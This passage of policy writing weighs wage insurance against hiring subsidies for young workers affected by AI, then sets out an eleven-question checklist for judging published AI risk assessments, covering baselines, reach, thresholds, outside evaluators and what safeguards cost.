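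Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that it brought people back to work sooner and raised their long-run earnings, but the American programme they studied was for workers aged 50 and over. AI's clearest possible effect so far is on people aged 22–25, many of whom were never hired and so have no lost wage to insure. A subsidy for employers who hire and train beginners would fit this problem better, though some of the money would go to hires that employers would have made anyway. If a $5,000 subsidy goes to 100,000 beginners and only 20,000 of them would not have been hired without it, each additional job costs $25,000.

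### A checklist for judging a published assessment

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers check the most important risk-management steps whenever they decide whether to go ahead with a model, and record which safeguards they considered and why they chose them. Readers can ask similar questions of any published assessment. Failing one of the first four questions is the most serious, because a threshold based on the wrong number is of little use.

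1. **What is the loss, and who suffers it?** "Harm to democracy" is too vague. "Eligible voters who miss the deadline" is something a researcher can count.
2. **What is the baseline?** The assessment should compare the system with what people used before AI, with the models already available, or with both, and say which.
3. **How many people does it reach?** Uploads, views and advertising dollars are not numbers of people.
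4. **Did researchers measure the outcome itself?** Recognising a fake is not the same as disbelieving it, and simulated voters are not voters. An experiment needs a comparison group and a follow-up.
5. **Which assumption would reverse the conclusion?** A cost-per-vote estimate, for example, should give the discount at which ads become cheaper than chatbots.
6. **Does the average hide a group that fares much worse?** Look for separate results by language, age and income.
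7. **What did the assessors leave out?** A risk outside the scope of the assessment isn't a risk they found to be small.
8. **What happens at the threshold?** The document should name the number, the action and the person who has to take it.
9. **Who checked the results, and could the company stop them from publishing?** Under the Code of Practice, a company can normally delay outside evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days.
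10. **Do the safeguards reduce the harm, and what do they cost?** Ask how many honest users, applicants or speakers each one blocks.
11. **When is the next review?** A new model, a serious incident or a sudden rise in use should bring the date forward.
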